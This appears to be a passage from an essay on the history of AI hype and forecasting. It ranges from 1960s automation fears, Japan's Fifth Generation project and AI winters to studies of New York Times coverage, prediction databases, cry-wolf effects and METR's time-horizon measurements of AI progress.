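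Some computer scientists encouraged these expectations. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be technically capable of any work a person could do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as rough physical work and face-to-face service. People who quote the prediction usually leave that out.

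Congress passed a retraining law in 1962 and created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. By the time the commission reported in early 1966, a tax cut and military spending had helped push unemployment below 4 percent. The commission blamed the earlier unemployment mainly on weak demand. It found that technical change had sped up, but saw no sharp break with the past and correctly judged one unlikely in the next ten years.

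The commission still recommended a guaranteed minimum income and public jobs for people who couldn't find work. Congress never enacted a guaranteed income for all families. The alarm that prompted the inquiry had mostly faded by the time there was a proposal to vote on.

### Keeping up with Japan

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Americans worried more about who would own the machines than about the machines themselves. In their popular 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing.

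American companies formed a research consortium, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law to reduce the legal risk of such ventures. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing program in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Britain's Alvey program, worth about £350 million, restored the AI funding that had ended after Lighthill's report.

Japan closed its project in 1992 after spending roughly $400 million. Its engineers had built working parallel computers, but ordinary machines had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted specialized ones. The American and British programs also paid for research on chips and on how people use computers, so they were not necessarily a waste. But both governments had acted in response to a rival's plan, and no official needed to believe that Japan would succeed on time.

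### A film and a security directive

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer, which then nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan saw it at Camp David when it came out in June 1983. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar, Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a break-in could really happen. Vessey replied a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government computers and communications.

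This is much better evidence of a film's influence than the story about Biden and *Mission: Impossible*, because Reagan asked a specific question and an official review followed. But the film was not the only influence. Kaplan recounts that Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had been warning about networked computers since 1967 and had advised the screenwriters. Newspapers also covered real teenage hackers from Milwaukee throughout the summer of 1983.

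The directive covered break-ins and eavesdropping, not a computer that decides to launch missiles, and nothing in it implied when such a computer might exist. It also gave the National Security Agency a large role in protecting civilian systems. Congress objected and in 1987 passed a law giving that job to a civilian agency.

### Driverless cars by 2021

In August 2016 Ford promised a fully driverless car for ride-hailing services by 2021. That October Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. News outlets widely reported both dates.

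The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017 without recording individual votes. The bill would eventually have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 vehicles a year that did not meet some existing safety standards, and it would have stopped states from setting their own rules for how the cars performed. A Senate committee approved a similar bill in October, but several Democrats held it up over safety and victims' right to sue. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. That Congress ended in January 2019 without either bill becoming law.

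Musk missed the date, and Ford's driverless venture, Argo AI, shut down in 2022. But Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities. People were wrong to take Ford's date literally or to decide in 2019 that the technology was never coming.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

Five cases chosen for being memorable can't show what coverage is usually like. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic it was, and noted whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and concerns.

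The share of articles mentioning AI fell in the late 1980s, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose sharply from late 2009. The tone changed much less, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one throughout the 30 years. In this newspaper, at least, disappointment with AI showed up mostly as less coverage rather than harsher coverage.

Specific worries about AI changed over time. Complaints about slow progress peaked in 1988 and then became less common. By the 2010s, the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, and worries about jobs had also grown.

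The figures for loss of control are rough, because Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in 30 years and counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers saw it. When they checked that rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. But they found a similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, which makes the recent part of the trend more believable. They did not record whether articles gave a date for human-level AI.

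For 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short summaries of articles, and just 40 of those mentioned AI, the first in 1977. Readers may still have read about thinking machines before then. Reporters in 1958 wrote about "computers" and "brains", so a search for "artificial intelligence" can easily miss coverage of the perceptron.

### Is AI always 20 years away?

A familiar joke is that human-level AI has been 20 years away for as long as anyone has worked on it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this with a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these dates to a single year, and about a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like 15 predictions that had already failed.

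The comparison of experts with non-experts contained an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction *rested on* expert authority, and they agreed that this was an error. As a result, both groups included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others. The table shows Armstrong's later analysis, which used better categories.

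| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although some contain few predictions. People who worked on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. Either they knew more or optimists were more likely to choose that work, and the table can't show which.

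The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then, so that group excludes forecasts made in 1970 for 2050, however foolish they were. A typical forecast from 2012 looked 15 to 25 years ahead, to between 2027 and 2037. That forecast hasn't failed yet, and many forecasters in 2026 would consider those dates reasonable or even late.

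The database may also exaggerate how optimistic experts used to be. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, taken near what he considers the peak of AI hype. Only 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years. Another 42 percent thought it would take more than 50, and these rarely quoted respondents were right that it would not arrive before 2022.

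One of the most quoted failed predictions may never have been made. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", but Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser is inclined to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Grace found that Armstrong and Sotala had classified a prediction by the article's author, the journalist Brad Darrach, as expert.

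### Did hype cause the AI winters?

Researchers call the periods when money and interest dried up "AI winters". In the usual story, scientists promised too much, governments noticed, and the funding stopped. Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and found that they disagree about when the first winter happened and, to some extent, about whether it happened at all.

Lighthill's report and a 1966 American report best support the usual story that unmet promises lead to funding cuts. The American report found that computers could not translate general scientific text and would not be able to soon. In both cases, reviewers compared results with promises, and the government cut funding afterward. Neural network research declined for a different reason, following a mathematical argument about what simple networks could do.

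Politics also put pressure on AI funding. The Mansfield Amendment required DARPA to pay for research with a military purpose rather than basic science, which would have hurt AI laboratories even if they had made no promises. Overall funding still held up better than the word "winter" suggests. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", and the computer designer Danny Hillis remembered "explosive growth" at MIT's laboratory in 1974, a year after the winter had supposedly begun.

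Funding shortages may cause hype as well as result from it. In 1982 Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, told Fortune that when money was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". If he was right, researchers who made more modest claims might not have won grants in the first place.

The AI boom of the 1980s is a poor precedent for a failed AGI forecast because it was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. The database that Muehlhauser used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. One expert system saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year. Sales of AI products grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and then the market collapsed. Researchers had already warned one another about disappointment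 in 1984, when they introduced the term "AI winter" at a conference panel.

Overpromising probably deepened some of the funding cuts, especially in Britain, but it can't explain all of them. The histories don't show that AI hype consistently leads to a funding collapse a few years later.

### Do technologies and issues follow a cycle?

Gartner, a consulting firm, sells the best-known version of such a rule. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) write that users and the media are typically overenthusiastic about a new technology at first, then a period of disillusionment follows, and eventually people understand what the technology is good for. Gartner places technologies on this curve each year to help companies decide when to buy.

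Few technologies seem to follow the whole curve. The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, estimated that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through gloom to wide use. Many spread without a slump, and of those that slumped, about six in ten never recovered. The curve also has no time scale, so a believer can fit almost any news to it, taking excitement as a sign that the peak is near and boredom as a sign that the trough has arrived. Neural networks fit especially badly because they attracted excitement three times, around 1960, in the late 1980s and after 2012.

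The political scientist Anthony Downs proposed a similar pattern for public problems in 1972, using the environment as his example. In Downs's issue-attention cycle, experts know about a problem before the public does. The public then discovers it with alarm and enthusiasm, realizes what a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, but more than it did at the start.

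*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for this pattern in 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that the paper lists, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs's idea that attention to an issue never quite falls back to its earlier level.

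That average should be read with some care because their "1930s" covers less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve. In defense, international affairs and welfare, the yearly rate of change still rose clearly after the peak. In transportation, however, it fell from about 2.2 changes a year before the peak to 1.8 after it. The rate also fell in housing, which is not on their list. Their table shows that education did not peak until the 1970s, so it has no later period to compare.

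A burst of attention sometimes leaves permanent institutions behind, as Baumgartner and Jones also argued. Neither model can be used to predict how long the attention will last or to distinguish a false alarm from a real one. Interest in the environment fell after 1970, but that decline did not make the air cleaner.

### Do missed dates make people ignore later warnings?

Critics of early AGI dates often cite the story of the boy who cried wolf. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported laboratory experiments in which people who expected an electric shock, and were then told it was cancelled, were less afraid when warned again.

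The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from American tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false alarm rate raised expected tornado deaths by 12 to 29 percent. But in *Cry wolf effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, the local false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they would take shelter. Most respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People may act differently in a storm than they tell a pollster they would, which could explain part of the conflict between the two findings.

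In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They followed advice less after many false alarms, and slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Giving them the probability of frost did help. If the same is true of AI, people will stop heeding predictions like "AGI by 2027" sooner when headlines leave out the probability.

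Reactions to false tornado warnings may not be a good guide to reactions to missed AGI forecasts. A tornado warning expires within the hour, and everyone can see whether the storm came. AGI forecasts come from many people who use different definitions, and few readers keep track of them. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) identifies vague wording as one of the main obstacles to judging old forecasts. The public's reaction to the warnings of September 2026, after the dates in *AI 2027* had been moved back and then forward again, is some evidence against widespread fatigue. The anger that Gary Marcus attributed to Sriram Krishnan suggests that a few attentive officials could react differently.

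A forecaster who gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2030 should lose only a little trust if 2030 passes without it. Suppose a reader is equally inclined to believe this forecaster and another who gives it a 3 percent chance. The first gave a 70 percent chance that AGI would not arrive by then and the second gave 97 percent, so the reader's confidence in the first should drop from 50 percent to about 42 percent. The miss is weak evidence against a forecast that put most of its probability on later years, though it would refute a forecast that AGI was certain by 2030.

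The failed AI predictions of the 1960s may have affected AI researchers more than the public. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered those predictions. Their caution was justified for decades. But Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, reports that the speed at which language models improved in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. The earlier failures may have made some of them too cautious.

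### What is different now?

The earlier forecasts failed for reasons that may no longer apply. Rosenblatt had a tiny network and a computer far weaker than a modern phone. The expert systems of the 1980s could not learn from examples. A forecaster who makes the same promise about a different machine may still be wrong, but critics need evidence about that machine to show why.

Ordinary people can also now test part of the claim themselves. Readers in 1958 had to take the Navy's word about the perceptron, whereas about half of American adults had used a chatbot by 2025. That experience helps them less in judging forecasts, because they can't tell from this year's model what next year's will do.

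Far more money is at stake now than in the AI boom of the 1980s. The AI industry was worth a few billion dollars in 1988, while in 2025 a handful of American technology companies spent hundreds of billions on equipment and buildings, much of it for AI. Spending on that scale makes progress more likely because it buys computing power, but it doesn't show that investors are right. Investors overspent on railways in the 1840s and on fiber-optic cable in the 1990s, and many lost their money even though the tracks and cables proved useful.

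At the 1984 panel, senior researchers urged their colleagues not to promise too much, whereas in 2026 many insiders think the public expects too little. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as AI progress at twice its earlier best sustained pace, with AI itself as the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. A company can be sued over false statements in such a filing, a risk the Navy did not face in 1958, although the word "may" makes Anthropic's claim much less definite.

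Insiders also made the bad forecasts of the 1960s, so being close to the work doesn't guarantee accuracy. The journalist Dylan Matthews argues for listening to insiders in *The AI people have been right a lot*. Matthews knew several people who staked their careers on AI about a decade ago. Matthews thought this was a poor bet and now admits having been wrong. But Matthews remembers these people because they became prominent, and others who made equally confident bets on other technologies are easier to forget.

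The biggest difference is that researchers can measure progress. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do software tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put this "time horizon" at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. Instead, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

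Critics have found problems with these numbers, but most of them don't undermine the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that errors in timing the human workers could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If so, the recent doublings were harder than many of the early ones, which makes the acceleration more impressive.

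A more serious limitation is what the tasks leave out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds that progress sped up in 2024, around the release of "reasoning" models, but cautions that work whose results are hard to check may not have sped up as much. METR's November tests included some of this work. Staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

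*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such trends with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of internal research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave task lengths 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Those from the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times too long for both. AI has therefore progressed faster than METR's own trend of early 2025 but, on real work, much more slowly than *AI 2027* projected. Both can be true because research tasks at a company are messier than tests with an answer key.
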